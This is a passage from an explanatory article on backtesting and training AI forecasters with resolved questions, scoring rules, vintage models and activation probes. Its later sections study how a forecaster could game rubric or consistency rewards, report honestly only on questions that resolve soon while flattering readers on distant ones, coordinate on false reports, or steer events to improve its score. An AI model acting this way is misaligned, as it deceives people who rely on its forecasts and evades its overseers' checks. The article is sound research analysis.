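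Paleka and colleagues found that a forecaster could deduce the answer in this way for at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset and at least 10% in another. They propose using a question only when a researcher could already have confirmed any of its possible answers. This usually means waiting for the deadline to pass, even if the event happens early.

Questions that researchers write from later news reports have another fault, because news mostly covers things that happened. One dataset asked whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of that dataset is similarly specific, though they call this estimate subjective. Even weak classifiers could get more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions right. Researchers also miss questions about things the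 news stops covering. If a company closes in January, few articles will mention its revenue that autumn, so nobody writes the question whose answer is zero.

### Search results from the future

Many backtests have relied on a search engine's date filter to hide later pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested such filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They took 393 resolved Metaculus questions, set the filter to the day each question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. A language model scored each page on whether it contained information from after that day. Its scores exactly matched those of human annotators on 76% of a test sample, and most disagreements were between neighbouring scores.

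| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one major leak | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with a page that reveals the answer | 41% | 55% |

Some pages had changed since publication. A missile database from 2017, for example, listed North Korean launches up to 2023. An article from 2016 had a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. An omission can also reveal an answer. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that runs to 2025 and lists no war suggests that there wasn't one by 2024.

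El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on scores using 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. A model's Brier score was 0.108 with the pages that contained major leaks, including those that revealed the answer. With only clean pages it was 0.242, almost the same as with no pages (0.244). Someone who saw only the first score might conclude that the model was an excellent forecaster. The average effect across all questions would be smaller, because the researchers chose these 93 for their leaks.

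A frozen archive prevents pages from changing, but the order of search results can still leak information about later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with the results limited to before December 2018, and the city's virology institute appeared prominently, although it became internationally famous only with COVID-19. FutureSearch's system has a milder version of this problem. It runs a live Google search and then removes any page not in its archive, so the remaining results are still ordered by Google's current ranking.

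Wang and colleagues rank their archive of 20.1 million news pages using only word statistics from before the forecast date. They add pages from the live web, but first an AI reviewer reads each page without seeing the question or the answer, and withholds it if it contains later information or its timing is unclear. The reviewer withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. When the researchers repeated the review of 3,087 pages with more computing effort, they found only 14 that had wrongly passed. A reviewer that knew the answer might catch more, but it might also remove a genuine old prediction because it was correct. All eight models they tested became more accurate with the screened search. Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate model without search, improved its Brier score from about 0.20 to 0.18, so screened documents seem to help a capable agent.

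### What the model already knows

Removing later pages doesn't help if the outcome was in the model's training data. Companies publish training cutoffs to tell users when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, but they don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, responded that it had no knowledge of any meeting that year between Presidents Biden and Xi. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, November 15. The date might have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a few months between the stated cutoff and the first question, or using only events after the model's release.

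GPT-5.4's accuracy without search fell from 69.2% to 52.7% when Chi and colleagues removed questions that opened before its cutoff. Question sets therefore become less reliable for testing newer models with later cutoffs. Claude Opus 4.7, with a cutoff of January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after the questions' dates on the second edition of FutureSearch's question set.

The third edition has 2,386 questions, asked as of late April or May 2026. Claude Opus 5 had the best score of any single model, 0.120 against 0.132 for Claude Opus 4.8. Its training data extends into May 2026, so FutureSearch looked for signs that it had learned the outcomes. When asked about five events from May, including the Kentucky Derby and Eurovision, the model named none of the winners. This is weak evidence that it hadn't learned the outcomes, because a model that could name the winner of one such event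 in five would still miss all five about a third of the time.

The timing of Claude's successes is more informative. A model whose training data included the outcomes should have its largest lead on questions that resolved soon after its cutoff, but Claude's lead was smaller there than on questions that resolved six weeks later. Claude also made fewer near-certain forecasts than most of the other models. FutureSearch can't rule out that Claude searched better because its training data included more recent news. Using that news is legitimate, since it dates from before the forecasts, but it makes the comparison with older models less fair.

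Alur and colleagues use another model to check very confident, correct forecasts for signs that the forecaster already knew the outcome, such as describing later events in the past tense. This check could miss a faint memory of the outcome that moves a forecast from 50% to 70%.

### Models that have read only old text

These tests cover a few months, because a backtest can't extend beyond the time between a model's cutoff and today. GPT-4o's cutoff allows horizons of about three years. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that older models can be tested on more past events, but are less capable and know less about recent trends. A twenty-year test in 2026 would need a model trained on nothing written after 2006.

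*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that modern models did not produce convincing results when asked to write as if in the past. Up to 20% of one model's answers contained disclaimers, such as a statement that it was not familiar with something "as of 1914". The alternative is to train a new model on old text alone, which Evans, in *Vintage Large Language Models*, calls a vintage model. Sarkar and Vafa (2024) recommended the same approach for financial research, where knowledge of later events can make a trading strategy look better than it was.

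*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Malamud, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes the models closest to what a long-range test needs, a series with a new training cutoff every month from 2013 to 2024. The 2013 models could forecast events in 2026, almost as far ahead as the cold question. But the largest model has only 4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Larger models came closer to unrestricted ones on tests of common sense and language, but those tests don't measure how well a 2013 model can forecast 2026.

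*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1931. The researchers measured the model's surprise at short New York Times descriptions of later events. Much like the logarithmic score, this measure depends on the probability the model assigns, in this case to the wording of each description. Surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off, according to the announcement quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*.

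So far, that result is weak evidence about forecasting skill. A satellite launch may score as surprising because the words are new to the model, while a president's resignation is described in familiar words. Every event on the list happened, so a model that rated everything plausible would also do well. The team has released a modern counterpart with the same design and amount of training computation, described on talkie-lm's page *talkie 13b*. Comparing the two models could show how much of the surprise comes from the wording of the descriptions. Levine and colleagues also plan to measure how forecasting improves with model size and worsens as the forecast horizon lengthens.

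Vintage models are weak partly because little usable old text exists. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks our world looks like in 2026* reports that training on standard machine transcriptions of old documents gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Leakage is a problem here too, because a book from 1925 may have a preface from 1960, or a library may have catalogued a book under the wrong year.

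Such leaks are hard to detect in a model with little knowledge. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 to test whether a model can recall anything after its cutoff. Failure on later events is evidence of a clean training set only if the model can recall earlier ones. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained only on historical text were the best at recognising which answers fit a period, but couldn't compete with commercial models at writing answers themselves. A forecaster that has to reason its way to a probability needs both abilities.

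If a vintage model forecasts twenty years ahead no better than chance, a stronger model might have succeeded. Researchers could learn more from a series of models with the same cutoff but different sizes, by checking whether the models that do better at three months also do better at ten years. They would still have to assume that the pattern holds for models far larger than any in the series.

Choosing the questions without hindsight is also harder over such a long period. *Predicting History* tested machine-learning models on digitised archives and found that the models missed many documents that people later considered important and overestimated the importance of others. If a researcher today asks a 1930 model whether any country will build an atomic bomb by 1950, the question itself gives away that the idea is worth considering. She could use only questions that people were asking in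 1930, but those may leave out the developments that mattered most.

### One run of history

Even a backtest with no leakage covers only one version of events. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasting the politics of 2025 from 2023, when a presidential election looks like an even bet. Suppose each of a hundred questions has an 80% chance of Yes if one candidate wins and 20% if the other does. A forecaster who says 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who assumes the first candidate will win and says 80% every time expects 0.16 if he is right and 0.52 if he is wrong. His average is 0.34, which is worse, but he will beat the better forecaster half the time, so if many developers enter a test like this, a gambler will probably win.

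Using many questions doesn't solve this problem if they all come from the same few months. For example, about 8% of the questions that Bosse and colleagues generated were about diplomacy over the war in Gaza. If the differences between two agents' scores have a correlation of just 0.01 between questions, 1,417 questions give as much information as about 93 independent ones. The published margins of error were calculated as if the questions were independent, so they may be too small.

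Developers can also fit their systems to the past by accident. The confidence interval for one comparison in the second edition implies a standard error of about 0.0036. If a developer tried twenty equally good versions with independent errors of that size, the top scorer would appear about 0.007 better than it was. FutureSearch's own system, which combines several forecasts, beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.011 on that edition. A later version beat Claude Opus 5 by 0.005 on the third edition, which suggests that the gain from combining forecasts did not come only from fitting the system to one autumn's questions.

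A quiet test period may also hide the errors that matter most when things change. Liptay and colleagues had human experts review 130 of Claude Opus 4.6's worst forecasts, and the experts found serious reasoning errors in 24. One kind of error was continuing to rely on a base rate after something had disrupted the process behind it, a habit that improves the score when nothing is disrupted.

Testing several periods would help, but there are few long ones to test. With a new vintage model every fourteen years, starting from a cutoff at the end of 1930, researchers could test only six separate fourteen-year forecasts, the last ending in 2014. None of those periods included AI systems able to do medical research, one of the developments most likely to make the 7% forecast for colds inaccurate.

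## Training AI forecasters, and whether they report what they believe

Developers can also train a forecaster on the outcomes they use to score a backtest. In reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question several times, a program scores each answer, and the training process adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Scoring each forecast against the outcome pushes the model towards more accurate probabilities. Most developers use questions that resolved after the model's training data ended, because training takes thousands of outcomes and they don't want to wait for new ones.

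### Learning from resolved questions

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket and 100,000 program-generated ones. For each question, they picked a random date between its opening and scheduled close and gave the model news from before that date. The reward was the negative of the Brier score. The model saw each question only once, because on a second pass it would have learned the outcomes instead of how to forecast.

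On later Polymarket questions, the average of seven of the model's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1 and 0.151 for the market price. In simulated bets on 1,265 questions, the model made $52 on an outlay of $433. Almost all the profit came from questions the market priced at 40–60%. When the market was confident, betting against it did no better than chance.

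*Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines in March 2026, describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Mantic used roughly 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen before a given date. Research agents first gathered material on each question, and Mantic trained only the model that turns this material into a forecast. On Metaculus questions from the spring of 2025, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The improvement is roughly equivalent to giving the actual outcome a probability of 69% instead of 65%, and it put the model slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. When Mantic trained the model without the research and its own forecasting tools, the score rose by 3 points instead of 7.

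In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model, OpenForecaster, mostly on open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. The model gives an answer and the probability that the answer is right. A program wrote about 52,000 of these questions from news articles, and the researchers added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. OpenForecaster has only 8 billion parameters, but it had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b on 302 test questions. Some larger models gave the right answer more often.

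Training can also use questions that are still open. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model forecasts up to 500 events every evening. The system stores the forecasts, looks up the outcomes the next evening and then updates the model. This rules out leakage, but only for events that resolve within a day, such as the high temperature in Dallas.

All these horizons are short compared with the fourteen years of the cold question:

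| Training run | Longest horizon |
|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | No maximum stated; under five years or so for the Polymarket questions, since the site opened in 2020 |
| Thinking Machines and Mantic | 17 months at most, since all the questions date from August 2024 to December 2025 |
| Chandak and colleagues | One month after the newest article; up to about 18 months when the model gets no articles |
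| Han and colleagues | One day |

The 18-month figure assumes that OpenForecaster's knowledge cutoff is October 2023, one of two dates the underlying model usually outputs when prompted for its cutoff. Lightning Rod Labs, the company that generated Turtel and colleagues' extra questions, illustrates its method with a forecast made in February and scored in April.

### How a good scoring rule can train bad forecasts

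A strictly proper score can stop being proper when a training method rescales it. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each answer's reward with the average for all the model's answers to that question. It then divides the difference by the standard deviation of those rewards, so that every question has a similar influence. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and the model answers 0% once and 10% once. The training signal for the 0% answer is then:

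| Outcome | Chance | Without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't happen | 90% | +0.005 | +1 |
| Happens | 10% | −0.095 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.005 | +0.8 |

Training without the division discourages the 0% answer on average, as it should. Adding the division makes training strongly encourage that answer, because being slightly better nine times then outweighs being much worse once. Prizes for first place distort tournaments in a similar way.

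Turtel and colleagues saw this happen. With the standard method, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, 7.9% were. Mantic also left out the division, as did Chandak and colleagues.

Even a score that remains proper may give a model little incentive to learn. Chandak and colleagues adapted the Brier score for open-ended questions so that a right answer with stated probability q earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one loses q². If the answer has a chance c of being right, stating q = c gives the highest expected reward, which is c². A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has an expected reward of only 0.01, compared with 0 for answering "Unknown" with a probability of zero. The model they trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding one point for every correct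 answer raised the expected reward for the same guess to 0.11 without changing the best probability to state, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers.

Faulty questions can harm training more than a faulty reward. More than 40% of the questions that passed Chandak and colleagues' first checks contained their own answers. Training on 30,000 questions with these leaks left in made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 10,000 carefully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

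### When a substitute measure becomes the reward

Questions about 2040 have no outcomes yet, so a developer might reward an AI forecaster for scoring well on a substitute measure. Most of the evidence linking such measures to accuracy comes from forecasters who weren't trying to raise their scores. Training reinforces whatever raises the score most easily, which may not improve the forecasts.

The easiest way for a model to raise its rubric score is to rewrite the rationale without changing the probability. It could add a comparison class, a paragraph on the opposite view and a few tentative words to any forecast. Han and colleagues say that the company UniPat AI already trains a forecaster with rubric scores for its process, and that this leaves a gap between the training signal and the real aim. Their objection is theoretical, since they didn't observe UniPat's model gaming its rubric.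 The closest evidence is the earlier finding from Prophet Arena that asking models for reasoning in a form a judge could grade barely changed their Brier scores.

Rewarding some features of the text can still be useful. Turtel and colleagues trained one model on outcomes alone, and it began to switch between English and Chinese and leave out parts of sentences. They then deducted reward for gibberish, stray passages in other languages and missing explanations, which made these faults less common. The reward still included the Brier score, so a model couldn't do well by explaining a bad forecast in clear English.

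Consistency is even easier to fake. As described earlier, a forecaster can pass all ten of Paleka and colleagues' checks by treating every basic question as a separate fair coin toss. When Yuan and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to make its forecasts consistent, it did so but became less accurate. They gave the model an instruction rather than a reward, but a reward for consistency alone would favour the same behaviour.

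Training on outcomes doesn't reliably produce consistency either. Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster on the questions about events up to 2028 that Paleka and colleagues had released. They report in their main text that training made the model 44% more consistent on the arbitrage measure and 19% on the frequentist one, but their detailed table shows only 15% and 4%. Arbitrage violations on negation, the simplest check, rose by 46%, so a developer who looked only at that check would have thought the training had failed.

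The easiest way to earn a reward based on agreement is to give whatever number the other forecasters will give. Copies of one model could settle on the market price, or on 20% for everything. Participants in Gao and colleagues' experiment learned to coordinate on false reports within a few rounds, and reinforcement learning consists of many such rounds. Qiu and colleagues did not report this problem when they trained a model by peer prediction, but they used a fixed set of 120,000 answer pairs, so the model could not try new ways of answering and have them scored.

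A developer could reward a model for matching outcomes on questions that resolve soon, and for scoring well on a substitute measure on distant ones. This would keep the near-term forecasts accurate, but the model could still game the substitute on any question it could recognise as distant.

### Honest only when the answer is near

The alternative is to train only on questions that resolve soon and hope that honest reporting carries over to distant ones. Here a model's "belief" means the most accurate probability it could produce from what it has learned. Suppose a model's belief that the number of colds will halve by 2040 is 7%. If it reports its belief on every question, it will output 7%. If it reports its belief only when the answer will come soon, and otherwise gives answers that readers like, it might output 20%, because people enjoy hearing that colds may soon be rarer.

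The two policies give identical forecasts on near questions, so they earn identical rewards in training, and testing the model on more near questions can't distinguish them. If a developer initially thinks the selective policy is a tenth as likely as the honest one, 110,000 resolved questions won't change that ratio.

A model could follow the selective policy without any plan to deceive. A language model first learns to predict text, and text about last month describes what happened, while text about 2040 contains only opinions. Training on outcomes might teach the model to forecast near events but leave it predicting what people would write about distant ones. Its 7% would then be a prediction of what an expert would write about colds, even if the model had learned enough about medicine to make a better forecast.

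#### Is the selective policy too complicated to learn?

One reason for optimism is that the selective policy needs an extra rule that earns no reward in training. If training tends to find simple policies, it should find the honest one. But the extra rule may add very little complexity, because a good forecaster already has to work out how far away the deadline is. Which policy is simpler also depends on how the model starts out. If it begins by imitating experts on every question, changing its behaviour only on near questions may be a smaller step than changing it everywhere.

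Some evidence suggests that training a model on one kind of question can do little for its forecasts on another. Chandak and colleagues trained the same model on 20,000 yes-or-no questions, 20,000 open-ended ones, or 10,000 of each. Its score on open-ended questions, where higher is better, rose from −0.009 to 0.086 after open-ended training but only to 0.004 after yes-or-no training. Open-ended training alone didn't improve forecasts on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions either. These results concern skill, and honesty might spread more easily between formats. Still, skill failed to spread even though nobody had rewarded the model for treating the two formats differently.

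#### Hiding the date

A developer could try to hide from the model whether a question resolves soon or far in the future, but the right probability depends on the deadline. An event with a 0.5% chance of happening each year has about a 0.04% chance within a month and a 7% chance within fourteen years, so a model needs the deadline to give either figure.

Mantic's system suggests a way to avoid this. Its model describes several scenarios for when an event will next happen and gives each a weight. Together these produce a curve of probability over time, from which the system reads the probability for the deadline. A developer could instead ask for the whole curve without naming a deadline, then score it at a randomly chosen date.

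But the developer can only score dates that have passed. Suppose two curves are identical through the end of 2028, when both give 1%, and then one rises to 7% by 2040 and the other to 30%. They will get the same score on every date before 2029. The developer could allow only simple curves, so that the early part determines the rest, but the figure for 2040 would then depend on the developer's choice of curve as well as on the model's belief.

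#### Passing off the past as the future

Another idea is to give a model documents from before 2010, ask it about 2024, and score the answer immediately. If the model couldn't distinguish such questions from real ones about the distant future, training would penalise the selective policy. This can work over short periods. The model behind OpenForecaster, released in April 2025, usually treated questions about 2024 as questions about the future. Over fourteen years, though, a capable model will have been trained on text about the events, and the vintage models that haven't been are still weak.

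A model that is unsure whether its forecast will be scored might report honestly if it weighs its expected reward. The prompts in Chandak and colleagues' data include a warning that a question "might be from the past". Suppose a model assigns probability ε to a question about 2040 being a disguised past question that will be scored. If it believes 7% but reports 20%, its expected Brier penalty rises by ε × (0.20 − 0.07)², or 0.0169ε. But if ε is 1%, the increase is less than 0.0002, so even a small reward for pleasing readers would outweigh it. A model that had learned different habits for near and distant questions might not make this calculation.

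### What carries over to other tasks

Training OpenForecaster on forecasts also improved its calibration on tests of obscure facts (SimpleQA) and difficult exam questions (GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro), none of which involves the future. It seems to have learned more generally to match its confidence to its chance of being right.

Chandak and colleagues also split their test questions by month. All the models did gradually worse from May to August 2025, but the trained ones kept their lead. This is mildly encouraging for longer horizons, although the questions cover only four months and August had just 47 of them.

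Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues explain in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) that models often train on problems where each answer is simply right or wrong. This can make a model more accurate but worse calibrated, because the reward penalizes a confident error no more than a cautious one. Success on mathematics problems therefore isn't enough to show that a model will state honest probabilities elsewhere.

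All these transfer tests use questions with known answers. They show whether training extends to new subjects and formats, but a model that is honest only when someone can check its answers would also do well on them. The consistency tests on questions up to 2028 are more relevant because most of those outcomes were still unknown. But the gains on those tests were small, and a model can give consistent forecasts without reporting what it believes.

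### Reading the model's internal state

If a model's stated probability can't be trusted, a developer could look for its belief in its internal calculations. Sarfati and colleagues, from the companies Goodfire and Eternis, tried this with Eternis's 8-billion-parameter forecaster. Without changing the forecaster, they trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it calculates while processing text). Each probe learned from resolved questions to estimate the chance that the model's answer was right.

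They compared a probe's estimates with the model's stated confidence, and repeated the test on two general-purpose models. In the table, ranking is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that were right.

| Model | Ranking, probe | Ranking, stated | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated |
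|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The Eternis model was overconfident. When it stated 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time. The probe largely corrected this, but it was no better than the stated figures at separating right answers from wrong ones. A developer might therefore get much of the same benefit from a simple table that converts 93% to 70%. In a similar test on mathematics, with a model that had already had calibration training, stated confidence corrected in this way had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe.

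The evidence of unreported knowledge is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air, where the probe also ranked answers better. The probe kept its lead when Sarfati and colleagues removed cases in which the model had already stated a probability during its reasoning. A similar check on GLM-4.7-Flash left a smaller lead that could have been due to chance.

#### Whether the reasoning explains the forecast

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the Eternis model's written reasoning reflects the evidence that affects its forecasts. They removed news articles from the model's prompt one at a time. Removing an article moved the forecast by more than five percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of those cases (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance.

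That may overstate the problem, because each forecast was the average of only three runs. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of ten points, the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about eight, so a change of five points would often be due to chance, and there would be nothing for the reasoning to explain.

When the researchers added a fabricated article, the model acknowledged its influence much more often. It adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81.2% of 489 questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. An overseer could have spotted the influence in most cases, but the model was also worryingly easy to mislead.

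Sarfati and colleagues call their probe a "lie detector" because its readings moved with the forecasts even when the reasoning didn't change. In the 107 unexplained cases, the readings moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time. But an overseer can already see that the forecast has moved. She needs to know why, and the probe's estimate doesn't identify which article caused the change.

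Their most important result for anyone grading rationales comes from a larger Eternis model with 32 billion parameters. They compared its usual answers with those it gave immediately, without written reasoning. The two matched on 67% of test questions, and the stated confidence was almost the same. Reasoning before answering raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points and corrected just 4% of the wrong immediate answers. A rubric reward could therefore greatly improve this model's rationales while leaving most of its forecasts unchanged.

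#### The probe's missing labels

A probe, like the forecaster, can only learn from questions whose answers are known. On questions that resolve soon, a probe that reads the model's belief and one that reads some other sign of accuracy can give the same results. They may give different results on questions about 2040, and nobody has the answers needed to tell which probe is reading the belief.

One plausible sign of this kind in the data is whether the news articles in the model's prompt contained the answer. The Eternis model was right 86–94% of the time when they did and 26–33% of the time when they didn't. A probe could do fairly well by detecting this difference, but no article available today contains the outcome for colds in 2040. Probes that read the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning, already had a ranking score of about 0.76. These probes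 may have been measuring how easy the question was rather than what the model believed about a particular answer.

The probe was also less reliable on unfamiliar questions that had resolved. Its calibration error rose from 0.044 on the main test to 0.140 on questions from the news outlet Al Jazeera, though the stated probabilities had a higher error there, 0.178. Since a change of news source roughly tripled the probe's error, its error at a horizon ten times longer is hard to predict.

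Researchers could partly test the gap by training a forecaster to misreport its beliefs about sport but not about politics, then checking whether a probe trained on politics recovers its beliefs about sport. If the probe failed, nobody should rely on it for forecasts about 2040. Success would be encouraging, but misreporting that developed naturally might work differently inside the model from misreporting that researchers had trained into it.

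### Forecasts that change the event

All this assumes that the event doesn't depend on the forecast. If it does, a model can improve its score by making the outcome easier to predict. Suppose donors will support a medical project only if a published forecast gives it at least a 10% chance of success. It has a 20% chance with their money and a 2% chance without it. Both 20% and 2% are accurate once published, because each forecast leads to the funding decision that makes it true. But their expected Brier scores are 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. Lower scores are better, so the scoring rule rewards the model for forecasting 2%, which leaves the project unfunded.

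In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues show that when a prediction is "performative", meaning that it affects its own outcome, the report with the best expected score generally doesn't match what the forecaster believes will happen after she makes the report.

Suppose a project has a 10% chance of success if the forecast is 0%, and every ten points in the forecast attract enough money to add 2.5 points to that chance. If the model says p, the chance becomes 0.1 + 0.25p, and the expected Brier penalty is

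(0.1 + 0.25p)(1 − p)² + (0.9 − 0.25p)p² = 0.1 + 0.05p + 0.5p².

The only accurate forecast is 13.3%, since 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.133 = 0.133, with an expected penalty of 0.116. But the expected penalty is lowest at p = 0, where it is 0.1, so the model does best by forecasting a 0% chance for the project, although its own estimate of the chance would then be 10%.

Weaker effects also distort forecasts. Unless the best report is 0% or 100%, it differs from the true chance by the strength of the effect multiplied by the report's distance from 50%. If raising a forecast by ten points raises the chance by one point, a model that gets its best expected score by saying 7% must believe the chance is about 11.3%.

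Training on resolved questions never rewards steering, because a new forecast can't change an old event. But it also can't distinguish a policy that ignores the forecast's effects from one that picks whatever report will score best given those effects. The two policies give the same answers about the past but could differ on a published forecast about 2040, which donors and governments would have fourteen years to act on. Training on live questions could reward steering directly, though probably not in Han and colleagues' system, which stores its forecasts until the next day and uses questions about things like the weather.

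Oesterheld and colleagues prove that other scoring rules can bring the best-scoring report as close as desired to an accurate one if the question has two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, but that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Even with two outcomes, a rule that ensures accuracy doesn't solve the donors' problem, because 2% and 20% are both accurate and the rule may still favour one of them.

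A developer could instead keep a random share of the forecasts sealed and score only those. A sealed forecast can't affect the event, so the forecaster couldn't raise its score by steering the event. For the cold question, those forecasts would have to stay sealed until 2040. The published forecasts would also give the chance that colds halve if nobody reads the forecast, which is the wrong figure for a donor who has just read it.
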